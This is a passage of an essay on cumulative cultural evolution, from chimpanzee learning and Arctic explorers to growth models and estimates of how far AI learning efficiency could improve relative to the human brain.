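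Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues ran a similar test at a chimpanzee sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None of 66 chimpanzees managed this in three months. After the researchers trained one animal in each of two groups, 14 others learned the skill.

An animal's failure to invent something in a few weeks or months does not prove that it never could. Still, these results make it hard to argue that only humans, or only animals with large brains, can learn what they could not invent themselves. People designed both skills and taught them to the first animal, though, and neither experiment shows animals adding improvements until the result is more than any of them could invent alone. That is the part of the ratchet that appears so rare. The primatologist Victoria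 Horner fairly summarized the chimpanzee evidence years earlier, in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*. She thought humans were far better at cumulative culture, but did not think the data showed that chimpanzees lacked it completely.

### Explorers without local knowledge

Boyd and colleagues' most vivid evidence comes from expeditions that ran into trouble where other people lived comfortably. In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, sailed in search of the Northwest Passage with two ships, a large library and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island. When food ran short the crew set out on foot, and all 129 men on the expedition died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. Yet the Inuit name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat", and, as Boyd notes in *Culture*, Inuit had raised children in the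 region for at least 700 years.

The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He sought out the local Netsilik people, who taught him and his crew to sew clothes from animal skins, catch seals and drive dog teams. The whole crew survived the stay, and the expedition later completed the Northwest Passage.

The comparison is suggestive but far from a controlled experiment. Amundsen and his six companions needed far less food than Franklin's 129 men, and lead from tinned food may have weakened Franklin's crew. The Netsilik hunted in small groups and might not have been able to feed so many people in one place either.

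An Australian case shows more clearly what knowledge was missing. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek, in the dry interior. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern with starchy spore cases. The explorers learned to gather and grind nardoo themselves and ate large amounts of it, but they grew steadily weaker. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the Yandruwandha way of preparing it, which the explorers had only partly copied, appears to have reduced the danger. Burke and Wills died, while King lived with the Yandruwandha until a rescue party arrived. Historians still debate how much the enzyme mattered, because lack of food and exhaustion may also have contributed to the deaths.

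These cases show that intelligence cannot quickly replace knowledge that a community built up over centuries. They are weaker evidence about what separates humans from other animals. The British sailors and the Netsilik had the same kind of brain, so the difference between them must have come from something else, such as knowledge. But a chimpanzee raised by the Netsilik would not have learned to sew a waterproof boot. Pinker could also reply that individual Inuit originally reasoned out each technique, with far more time and less hunger than Franklin's men had.

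### Lost technology and the size of the population

If knowledge accumulates in a population, a small or isolated group should sometimes lose it. Boyd and colleagues' best-documented case is the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of the older people who knew how to make complex tools, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Visitors in the 1850s and 1860s found a community without the kayaks, bows or three-pronged fishing spears that other Inuit used. Arctic char were plentiful in the streams, but people could not catch them efficiently.

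The Polar Inuit remembered their lost tools, including the kayak, but could not recreate them. Around 1862, migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population, which had been shrinking, began to grow. Their new kayaks had the broad Baffin Island shape, which supports the view that they had relearned kayak building from the migrants.

Tasmania is a larger and more disputed case. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago, and its people gradually came to use a simpler set of tools than their mainland neighbours, without bone tools or fishing gear. In 2004 Joseph Henrich proposed a model of how this could happen without any decline in intelligence. Each generation has *N* learners, and all of them try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Most fall short by an amount α, which is larger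 for harder skills. Their results also vary by an amount β, and a few lucky or inventive learners surpass their teacher. The average skill then changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

The first term is the typical loss in copying. The second grows with the population, because the best of many attempts is likely to be better than the best of a few. Skill rises if the second term is larger and falls if it is smaller. The break-even population is e^(α/β − 0.577), which is about 620 learners for a skill with α/β equal to 7 and about 4,550 for a harder skill with a ratio of 9. A population that shrinks from 5,000 to 1,000 would keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one.

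Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the prediction in 2010 on the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies. Larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. But ten societies is a small sample. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the wider evidence does not support the model. In many foraging societies, people learn mainly from parents and close relatives, not from the best practitioner in the population. Studies of other foragers have found that toolkits depend more on how risky the environment is than on how many people live there. Some archaeologists think Tasmanians gave up fishing because they had better sources of food.

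That last reply does not work for the Polar Inuit, who took up the lost tools as soon as they could. Their history shows that a community can lose useful knowledge and fail to reinvent it for about 40 years. But they lost their experts suddenly, while Henrich's model describes slow decay through imperfect copying, for which there is much less evidence.

### Improvement without understanding

The two accounts also differ on whether people understand the improvements they make to a technology. If reasoning drives an improvement, somebody should understand why the new version works, whereas selective copying could perhaps produce it without anyone understanding why.

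Fijian food taboos seem to fit the second pattern. Boyd and colleagues describe rules that stop pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating certain sea creatures, which reduces the risk of fish poisoning. The women share these taboos but give quite different reasons for them. Reasoning can even be harmful. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, discuss bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible. With less processing, it may still contain too little cyanide to taste but enough to do serious harm over the years. A clever cook who dropped the apparently useless steps would therefore see no reason to bring them back.

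Children seem inclined to trust such steps. When an adult includes plainly unnecessary actions in opening a puzzle box, children copy those too, while chimpanzees mostly skip them and open the box more efficiently. The same trust lets useless or harmful customs spread, as Boyd and colleagues acknowledge.

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether people can improve a technology without understanding it. Participants worked in chains of five. Each person had five attempts to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible by moving four weights along its spokes, and the next person saw the last two arrangements and their speeds. The wheels became faster along the chain, but participants got no better at predicting which of two wheels would win. In another set of chains, people also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked. These theories were usually incomplete and led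 later participants to concentrate on one factor and neglect the other.

The wheel had only four sliding weights to adjust, and participants learned its exact speed after each attempt. Trial and error may work less well on a problem with thousands of parts or slow feedback. The experiment shows that understanding is not always necessary, but it doesn't measure how often understanding helps.

Researchers can rarely tell from history alone which process was at work. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, simulated a population in which each person has a tool with a quality score from 0 to 100. In one version, learners prefer to copy the best tool, and any changes they make are random. In another, they copy a random person's tool but tend to change it for the better, as people who understood it might. Scores rise towards 100 in both versions. An archaeologist who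 found a series of improving tools could not tell from the trend alone whether people had improved them through reasoning or by copying the best ones.

### When knowledge began to accumulate

Stone tools provide the longest record of what people and their ancestors could pass on. Stout and Hecht note that the earliest tools appeared hundreds of thousands of years before any sign of larger brains. For a long time tools were rare and patchy and did not noticeably improve. By 2.6 million years ago, toolmakers were striking sharp flakes from a core, and at some sites they seem to have copied particular methods closely. Toolmaking became common only after about 2 million years ago, when brains and bodies were also growing. More demanding hand-axes followed around 1.7 million years ago, and finer ones around 0.7 million years ago.

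None of these dates directly marks the start of cumulative culture, because each individual could have reinvented a simple tool. In 2024 Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault tried to find when reinvention stops being plausible. They counted the distinct procedures needed to make stone tools over 3.3 million years, and compared them with what apes, untrained people and random flaking can produce. Toolmaking clearly exceeded that baseline from about 600,000 years ago. Accumulation could have begun earlier in wood, hides or plant foods, which seldom survive, so this is better read as the latest date for its start.

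### How far brains and culture can be separated

By the time toolmaking passed that baseline, brains and culture had probably been influencing each other for well over a million years. When useful skills are hard to learn, selection favours individuals who learn them well, and such learners can retain harder skills. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, even treat advanced human abilities such as collective problem-solving as results of selection for passing on culture, whereas others had described them as causes of culture.

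Stout and Hecht take a middle position. They point to a series of changes in the brain circuits that connect seeing an action with performing it, and doubt that a single event or mental adaptation started human culture. These circuits are more developed in chimpanzees than in macaques, and more again in humans. They help with both individual toolmaking and learning from others, so a larger capacity for one probably improved the other. Toolmaking also requires both instruction and individual practice. A novice can be told how to strike a stone but still has to practise for months, and volunteers who trained for an average of 167 hours showed little gain in control of the strike.

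Learning also changes the brain within a lifetime. When people learn to read, a particular patch of the visual system comes to recognize writing, which is too recent for the brain to have evolved for it. Training in ancient toolmaking methods alters connections in adults' brains. Hecht, Pargeter and colleagues (2023), in *Neuroplasticity enables bio-cultural feedback in Paleolithic stone-tool making*, found that people with experience of other crafts made better stone tools at the start and that training then changed their brains more. A test of an adult's "individual" ability therefore partly measures culture.

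The effects of culture and individual brainpower can still be separated over short periods. Culture largely explains why the Netsilik could do things in the Arctic that Franklin's crew could not, and it explains most of the change in human life since people left Africa. Over the longer period in which the brain tripled in size, we can't sensibly assign each a percentage of the credit, because neither would have developed so far without the other.

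Yudkowsky's picture of the brain as the fixed part of human progress fits the last ten thousand years well. Over two million years, however, better methods did lead to better brains, but only through natural selection, which took thousands of generations. The feedback did not speed up steadily, either. About a million years separate the early hand-axes from the late ones, and Stout and Hecht see no reason to assume that such a loop, once started, keeps itself going.

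## Is cultural evolution a transition comparable to earlier ones in the history of life?

The slow feedback between methods and brains gave humans a large store of useful information that passes between generations outside the genes. Some biologists rank this change with the origin of complex cells and of animals. If they are right, evolution has already replaced a slow method of improvement with a faster one, and culture is a much stronger precedent for self-upgrading systems than a series of clever inventions would be.

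### What counts as a major transition

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry tried to explain why some lineages have become far more complex, although nothing in evolutionary theory requires it. They proposed that complexity had risen through a few major transitions, which changed how living things store and transmit information. In many of them, things that had reproduced independently became parts of something larger and could reproduce only within it.

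The complex cell is one example. The ancestor of plants, animals and fungi probably formed when a bacterium began to live inside another microbe. Until then, the two had reproduced independently. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy, and they can no longer live outside a cell.

The evolution of multicellular bodies was another such transition. Liver cells divide into more liver cells and skin cells into more skin cells, although both have the same DNA. Chemical marks on the DNA help determine which genes are active, and cells copy these marks when they divide. Bodies therefore have an extra system of inheritance. They are also a new kind of individual, because a liver cell's genes reach the next generation only if the whole body has offspring.

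*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* lists language as the eighth and last item on the original list of major evolutionary transitions. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, shortened the list but kept human societies with language on it. He distinguishes limited heredity, which can pass on only a few types of message, from unlimited heredity, which can pass on more types than there will ever be individuals to carry them. An animal with ten calls has ten messages, whereas a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ strings of ten words. Even if only one in a trillion made sense, 10¹⁸ would remain. DNA also has unlimited heredity, because its small set of units can be arranged in a vast number of orders.

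A transition can come from a new system of inheritance or a new level of individual. The two often occur together, as they did in multicellular bodies, but Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) note in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* that one can occur without the other. Language is clearly a new system of inheritance, but critics of the 1995 list objected that it doesn't create a new level of individual, because people who share a language still have their own children.

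### The case that culture is taking over from genes

Timothy Waring, an economist, and Zachary Wood, an ecologist, think that humans are going through changes in both inheritance and individuality, and that the change in inheritance is driving the change in individuality. They made this argument in a 2021 review, *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, and developed it in a 2025 paper in *BioScience*.

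They begin with speed. A preprint, Waring and Wood's *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, adapts an equation that breeders use to predict how a trait will respond to selection:

change per year = *h*² × *S* / *G*

Here *h*² is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from inheritance, *S* is how far those who pass the trait on differ from the average, and *G* is the generation time in years. If *h*² is 0.5 and *S* is 2 units, the trait changes by 1 unit per generation. With a human generation of 25 years, that is 0.04 units a year. If people learn a practice and teach it to someone else within a year, the practice changes by 1 unit a year with the same *h*² and *S*. Waring and Wood think *h*² and *S* are also often higher for culture, because teachers correct mistakes and learners can choose whom to copy.

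The generation time in this calculation is the time it takes to pass on a practice, which can be much shorter than the time it takes to learn whether the practice works. A rumour can spread in minutes. Badly prepared manioc may take years to harm anyone, so people could copy a bad recipe many times before they had a reason to drop it. The speed of copying is therefore an upper limit on the speed of useful change.

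Waring and Wood then argue that culture increasingly solves problems before genes can, which they call "cultural pre-emption". When early herders began to drink milk, a gene that lets adults digest milk sugar spread over many generations, but today a person without the gene can take a pill or buy something else. Glasses correct poor eyesight, and caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died in childbirth. Each solution weakens natural selection on the genes involved. Caesareans slightly raise the chance that a daughter born by one will need one herself, which makes people more dependent on medicine.

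Culture's pre-emption of genetic evolution is recent. Waring and Wood accept that stone tools hardly changed for nearly two million years, probably because brains could not support a richer culture. They find little sign of such a limit since then. "Cultural evolution eats genetic evolution for breakfast," Wood says, more strongly, in *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, the University of Maine's announcement of the 2025 paper.

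Another part of the argument is that a person's survival increasingly depends on the society they live in. For example, nobody can perform a caesarean using only their own knowledge. It takes a hospital, a medical school and suppliers of drugs and instruments. Larger and better organised groups also tend to find solutions faster, which helps them grow further. The results are not always good for their members. Early farmers were less healthy than the foragers before them, but farming states were powerful and spread over most of the world.

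These examples make it plausible that much of human adaptation is now cultural, but they cannot establish how much. Kasser, Lala and colleagues note in *Not by selection alone* that many researchers see the evidence for genes and culture evolving together as limited to a few cases, such as milk digestion. They attribute this view partly to confusion about what should count as a case.

### Two measures that still need data

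Waring and Wood propose two numbers to track the transition. The first is culture's share of the variation in a trait that genes and culture explain between them:

cultural share = *C* / (*C* + *G*)

In this formula, *C* and *G* are the proportions of variation that culture and genes explain, respectively. If culture explains 30% of the differences between people in some trait and genes explain 20%, the cultural share is 0.6. The other number is the fraction of all variation in fitness (survival and reproduction) that lies between groups. If differences between countries account for a tenth of the variation in how many surviving children people have, this fraction is 0.1. Both numbers should approach 1 as the transition nears completion.

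Waring and Wood have not calculated either number from data. They judge from examples that humans have recently entered the stage of pre-emption and are far from the end, and they concede that genes still have an "overwhelmingly large role in shaping human traits". *Culture is reducing genetic heritability and superseding genetic adaptation* (Waring, Wood and Xue, 2022) described the idea as a hypothesis to test and suggested that heritability studies could guide the test. As of the 2025 paper, the long-term data collection was still being planned.

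Another problem with the cultural share is that it measures differences between people, not what they have in common. Suppose half the children in a country go to school. Schooling then explains much of the variation in reading ability, and the cultural share is high. Once every child attends an equally good school, genes explain more of the remaining variation and the cultural share falls, even though everyone now depends on culture to read. A falling share could therefore mean either that culture has become less important or that it has become universal.

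### Whether societies reproduce

The most serious objection to calling cultural evolution a transition in individuality is that societies do not reproduce as organisms do. The philosopher of biology Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, develops this objection from an argument by the biologist Daniel McShea, who distinguishes three ways one thing can outlast another under natural selection. A microbe can persist by going dormant until conditions improve, an aspen can grow by spreading across a hillside, and an animal can reproduce, leaving offspring that vary and compete.

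McShea argues that complex adaptations, such as eyes, require reproduction, ideally with many offspring so that selection has many variants to act on. Human societies mostly persist or grow instead of reproducing. The Roman Empire, for example, spread for centuries but did not produce many small, slightly different empires that competed with one another. McShea admits that this judgement is impressionistic, since nobody has measured how often societies reproduce. He also points out that people's specialised roles are mostly reversible, so an accountant can become a farmer, while a nerve cell can't become a muscle cell.

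The philosopher Kim Sterelny adds that forager communities had few neighbours to compete with and lasted a long time, so selection among them would have been slow. Foragers nevertheless adapted to new conditions fairly quickly, so some other process must have produced most of this adaptation. Individuals and families also moved freely between bands, taking their ideas with them.

Those who consider cultural evolution a transition have replied in several ways. Waring and Wood say that membership of a group need not be permanent or exclusive, and that one group's culture can displace another's without anyone dying. This accounts for people who move between groups but doesn't show that groups reproduce. Dinah Davison and Richard Michod suggest that the new individual is a bundle of traditions, such as those involved in hunting large game, rather than a group of people. Nejad Kourki answers that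 a tradition is more like a trait than an individual.

In *Human societal development*, the ecologist Yohay Carmel uses other criteria for a transition. He asks whether societies have grown, whether their members have specialised and whether those members could still live independently. By these criteria he finds six steps, from the first farming settlements to a global economy. Nejad Kourki agrees that people depend on each other more than ever, but this dependence does not make a society reproduce as a whole.

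The objection succeeds against the claim that societies are becoming individuals in the biological sense. It is much weaker against the claim about inheritance, and Nejad Kourki thinks the broader theory of major transitions may still help to explain human history. Culture can improve without competition between whole societies, because people can copy a neighbour's plough without adopting the neighbour's religion. The relevant question for a self-upgrading system is whether the new carrier of information makes improvement faster, and answering it depends partly on measurement.

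### How fast culture changes

In 2012 the archaeologist Charles Perreault compared rates of change in ancient technologies, such as pottery and stone points, with those in animal bodies in the fossil record. He measured proportional change so that he could compare the two directly. Cultural change was roughly 50 times faster, and it was still faster after he adjusted for differences in generation time between species.

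The comparison is harder than it sounds, because a measured rate depends on the time between the measurements. Suppose that the length of a bone or a tool goes up or down by 1 millimetre each century, with an equal chance of either. Many of the changes cancel out. The typical net change grows only with the square root of the number of steps:

| Time between measurements | Typical net change | Apparent rate per century |
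|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 1 mm | 1 mm |
| 100 centuries | 10 mm | 0.1 mm |
| 10,000 centuries | 100 mm | 0.01 mm |

The process is the same in every row, but it looks a hundred times slower over a million years than over a century. Fossils usually lie much further apart in time than archaeological finds, so a simple comparison exaggerates how fast culture evolves. Perreault avoided this by comparing rates over intervals of equal length.

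The same effect explains some of the apparent acceleration of culture. We have yearly records of modern products but only scattered finds from the Stone Age, and rates measured over shorter intervals come out higher even if nothing has sped up.

In 2020, Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues compared the pace of change in pop songs, cars, novels and medical papers with that in animal populations, including finches, moths and snails. Their main finding was that modern culture changed at about the same pace as many of the animals. This is evidence against the view that culture evolves faster on comparable scales, although Waring and Wood's 2021 review cites the study in support of that view.

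The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Moths and finches can breed within about a year, while people take a couple of decades, so an animal population under strong selection can change much faster than human genes do. Perreault concluded that culture lets a long-lived species adapt quickly, which normally only short-lived species can do. That can be true even if culture isn't faster than all biological evolution.

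Neither study measured improvement. A change in the harmonies of pop songs counts as evolution, but it doesn't make the next song easier to write. To find out whether culture has become better at improving things, researchers need to measure what people can do with its accumulated knowledge.

### The long record of growth

Economists often use population for this purpose. Before the industrial era, better ways to produce food mostly led to more people, so population roughly tracked the power of technology. According to *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information*, world population was perhaps six million just before farming began and has grown about 1,200-fold in the 11,000 years since. That is an average of one doubling about every 1,100 years, but growth sped up greatly over that time. At its peak growth rate in the 1960s, population was on course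 to double in about 35 years.

The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation in 1993. He assumed that everyone has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone else can then use the invention, so a larger population makes faster technical progress. He also assumed that population rises until it has used up the extra food this progress provides. Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size.

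Suppose a population is growing at 0.1% a year. Under Kremer's rule, its growth rate rises as it gets larger, so it doubles in 500 years, again in the next 250, and again in the next 125. The equation reaches infinity after 1,000 years, much like the 1960 population model that Thorstad uses as a warning.

Kremer found that growth rates had roughly followed this rule from a million years ago until the twentieth century. He also used a natural experiment, in which rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Eurasia and Africa. If more people produce more inventions, the largest region should have advanced furthest. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa together had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. This ranking fits the prediction, although the regions also differed in climate and in which plants and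 animals people could domesticate.

In Kremer's model, the acceleration comes from a growing number of inventors who are no cleverer than their ancestors. The acceleration ended when people in richer countries began to have fewer children, although technology continued to improve. Waring and Wood describe this fall in fertility as perhaps the strongest evidence that culture is overriding genetic reproduction. If they are right, the cultural change that lowered fertility also cut off the supply of additional inventors that had been speeding up cultural evolution.

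Hanson, by contrast, fitted a series of growth modes to estimates of world output over two million years in a 2000 paper. Within each mode, output doubles at a steady rate until a new mode takes over, in which it doubles much faster.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 144 times |

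If another jump of similar size followed, output would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson based the doubling time he suggested in 2008, between a week and a month, on this calculation. He presented it as weak evidence that a new mode might arrive within a century, and considered intelligent machines a possible cause.

The evidence is weak. Modern estimates of the world's population 12,000 years ago range from about one million to ten million. Estimates of ancient output are even less reliable, because they largely combine those population figures with assumptions about how much each person consumed. A pattern in the output figures may therefore reflect the assumptions. In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed this evidence and found little support for a steady acceleration before the industrial era.

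Hanson's three modes have only two jumps between them, so even perfect data would give only two ratios, which are a poor basis for predicting a third. Kremer's smooth curve and Hanson's steps also fit much the same history but imply different futures. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years also comes from the fitted curve, since the world economy has never sustained that pace. At its more recent growth rate of about 3% a year, it takes more than twenty years to double.

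Despite these problems, the record supports a rough pattern: over the very long run, growth became much faster while brains stayed nearly the same. A system can therefore speed up enormously by improving its methods and adding members. But we can't reliably predict from the record when another acceleration might happen or how fast it would be.

### How far culture upgrades itself

Culture has improved some of its own methods of improvement. Language lets people learn from mistakes that others made far away. Writing preserves knowledge more faithfully than memory does, and it made schools necessary, which produced more readers and writers. In *The dynamics of cultural systems*, Jansson (2026) describes how institutions such as schools and journals select some ideas over others and so influence what people learn and invent later. The scientific method is an especially useful filter because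 it gives people a reason to drop theories that make bad predictions.

Waring and Wood add that education saves people from reinventing what others already know, so they can put more of their creativity into new problems. Although more complex technologies take longer to learn, each of these inventions made later ones easier, and in that sense culture is a self-upgrading system.

Nobody designs a whole culture, however. People can redesign parts of it, as Sweden did in 1967 when it moved its traffic to the right-hand side of the road. But other parts are hard to change once people have built around them. Some neighbouring countries still have railways of different widths, and in 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter after its navigators expected metric units and the manufacturer used American ones. A designer with access to the whole system could have made such parts compatible without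 having to persuade millions of people to change together, as a society must.

Culture has also had very little control over the brain that does the learning, because until recently nobody could choose changes to its inherited design. Embryo screening and gene editing have begun to make that possible, but people seldom use them and both raise serious ethical objections. A society that used them to produce better researchers would still have to wait a couple of decades for each generation to grow up and start work.

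## What does human learning show about the room left for improvement?

A physicist's brain is much like a Stone Age forager's, yet a physicist can go from knowing nothing to doing original research in about 25 years, with a few hundred million words to learn from. This shows that such efficient learning is possible, so a machine that needs far more computation or experience to reach the same ability is not learning as well as it could. *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* argues that if people get more out of each unit of computation than current AI systems do, there must be better algorithms left to find.

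Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, uses a bridge to explain the limits of such evidence. Someone who counts 100,000 bricks in an old bridge knows that 100,000 are enough to build another, but not whether 50,000 would be. Human learning likewise shows what is enough. The evidence on how much better the best possible learner could be is much weaker.

### Words heard and words read

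*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives an upper estimate of about a million words heard per month in childhood, or 60 million by age five. A 20-year-old who also reads two or three books a week may have met 400 million. Children who hear little language get about 6 million words by age five and would reach only about 30 million by age 20 without reading, but they can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

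Frank estimated that the language models of the time learned from three to five orders of magnitude more language than people do. Training sets have grown since. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly 27 trillion words. That is nearly 70,000 times as many as Frank's keen reader had met by age 20, and about 900,000 times as many as the 20-year-old who heard little. A person would have to hear more than 40,000 words a second, day and night, to get through them all by age 20.

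Part of the gap exists because the model learns much more than a person does. Qwen3 handles 119 languages and dialects, and its training text covers more law, chemistry and computer code than anyone could read. Frank adds that psychologists usually give children simpler tests and more help than engineers give models.

Children also get a different kind of input. They see and touch the things that people talk about, and adults simplify their speech and respond to what a child says. But children born blind also learn to talk, so sight can't be essential.

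The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes a contest to train language models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by the age of 13. In the first round, in 2023, the best entries outscored some models trained on trillions of words. The tests focus on grammar and basic language understanding, so the result shows that those skills need much less text than developers usually supply, but not that a model could learn to reason about unfamiliar problems from so little.

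### The estimate

To measure the room for improvement in effective compute, researchers need to know how many operations a lifetime of learning takes. Carlsmith starts with the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ is probably enough to match the brain, given the right software. At that rate, a 32-year-old, who has lived about a billion seconds, has used about 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

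Davidson and colleagues compared this figure with a projection for GPT-6, which did not yet exist. Forethought's note on physical limits projects that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations to train if the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 were as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Software that learned as efficiently as a person could then reach the same level with a hundred-thousandth of the computation.

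Forethought expects further room for improvement above the brain, because a brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner. It has very little data for its size, and people spend only a small part of their lives in focused study. Someone who studied all the time instead of a tenth of the time would gain one order of magnitude from that alone. Brains also have to grow from living cells, and people can share what they know only through language. Forethought puts these gains together at 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, a range taken from Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Adding the first gap of 5 orders of magnitude gives a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. Twelve orders of magnitude would equal about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

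The range of 4 to 10 is mostly guesswork. Davidson and Houlden asked various people how large each gain might be. The highest guesses added up to 14, and Davidson and Houlden cut this to 10, partly because some of the gains might overlap. One commenter complained that the paper's 40 pages of simulations and economic models looked far more rigorous than the evidence justified. The complaint is fair for this part of the estimate, since nobody has measured any of the gains above the brain.

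### A lower starting point

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). That is at most 100 times the figure for a human lifetime. Using 10²⁶ instead of 10²⁹ shrinks the first gap from five orders of magnitude to two, and the total from 9–15 to 6–12. Neither Kaplan nor Davidson and colleagues made this calculation, which combines their numbers.

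The figure of 10²⁶ FLOPs may be too low for the most capable models. Anthropic said that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than that, and it believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The count covers all stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. But a commenter there pointed out that "most" could leave out Anthropic's largest models, and guessed that one of them had taken about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs.

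Our World in Data estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly a hundredth of what Forethought had projected for GPT-6. With this estimate, the first gap is three orders of magnitude and the total is 7 to 13.

These calculations assume that the model and the person are equally able, which is a rough approximation at best. A current model can recall far more facts than anyone alive, so its training produced more than one person's education does. But it may still learn an unfamiliar job less well than a new employee would.

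The revision lowers the estimate of how much computation it takes to train today's models, but on these assumptions the best possible learner would still need 10¹⁴ to 10²⁰ operations to learn what a person learns in a lifetime. If training took less computation than expected because algorithms improved, developers have already made some of the possible gains. If the projection was simply too high, those gains were never available. In both cases, a system that began to upgrade itself now would have less left to gain from software than the 2025 estimate suggested.

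### Whether an operation in a brain equals one in a model

The first gap also depends on treating an operation in a brain as worth the same as one in a model. Carlsmith doubts that "equivalent" has a clear meaning here, and asks how many bricks would be equivalent to a steel bridge. Even if the comparison makes sense, Carlsmith's range for the brain is wide enough to change the answer:

| Brain's operations per second | Operations in a billion seconds | Gap to a 10²⁶ model, in orders of magnitude | Total, with 4 to 10 added |
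|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 4 | 8–14 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 2 | 6–12 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0 | 4–10 |

In the last row, people learn no more per operation than a current model does, so all the remaining room for improvement comes from the guesses about learners better than the brain. Carlsmith also allows a chance of under 10% that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ operations a second, in which case today's models would already learn more efficiently than people by a factor of at least 10,000.

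The gap in words is more certain, because words are easier to count than a brain's operations, but it doesn't translate directly into effective compute. By the usual rule of thumb, the largest Qwen3 model took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, or roughly 2 × 10¹¹ per word. If a human brain performs 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime and takes in 400 million words, that is 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per word, more than 10,000 times as many. Much of the brain's computation goes to seeing and moving, but people may still need fewer words partly because they do more computation for each one. A machine that learned the same way would need less text but might not need less computation.

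### What evolution did in advance

Frank's first explanation for the gap in words is that evolution had shaped the brain long before the child heard any. Engineers usually start a model's training from random numbers, whereas a baby is born with circuits for seeing, moving and paying attention to faces, and perhaps with some grasp of objects and other people. A lifetime of learning might then be like the last stage of a very long training run, requiring little computation compared with the earlier stages. The researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ operations. If producing a human mind really took that much computation, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations used far less, and human learning is not evidence that machines learn inefficiently.

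The small size of the genome is a good reason to doubt that evolution stored much learned knowledge in it. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome would fit in about 0.8 gigabytes, compared with about 470 gigabytes for the largest Qwen3 model in its usual format. Even if every letter described the brain, there would be at most one letter for every 30,000 synapses, so most of the detailed wiring must come from growth and experience.

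A small genome can still be a great help. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that genes hold compact rules for wiring a brain, and that these rules let many animals do difficult things almost from birth. A foal, for example, can stand within a couple of hours. A short description can also be hard to find. A few hundred lines of code can define the architecture of a language model, but researchers took decades to work out what to write.

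Evolution's 10⁴¹ operations are therefore more like the computation used in AI research than the computation used in a training run. The lifetime figure is a reasonable guide to how much computation training could require once somebody has found a learner as good as the brain. It doesn't include the computation needed to find one, which a self-upgrading system would also have to do. The evolutionary figure probably greatly overestimates that amount, because natural selection works without foresight and was not directed at producing intelligence.

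### What schooling and literacy change

The guess of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude above the brain assumes that people learn far less than a better-taught or better-designed learner would. Schooling is the largest attempt so far to improve how people learn. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education raised IQ by about 1 to 5 points, depending on the research method, on a scale where one standard deviation is 15 points. The gain seems to last into old age.

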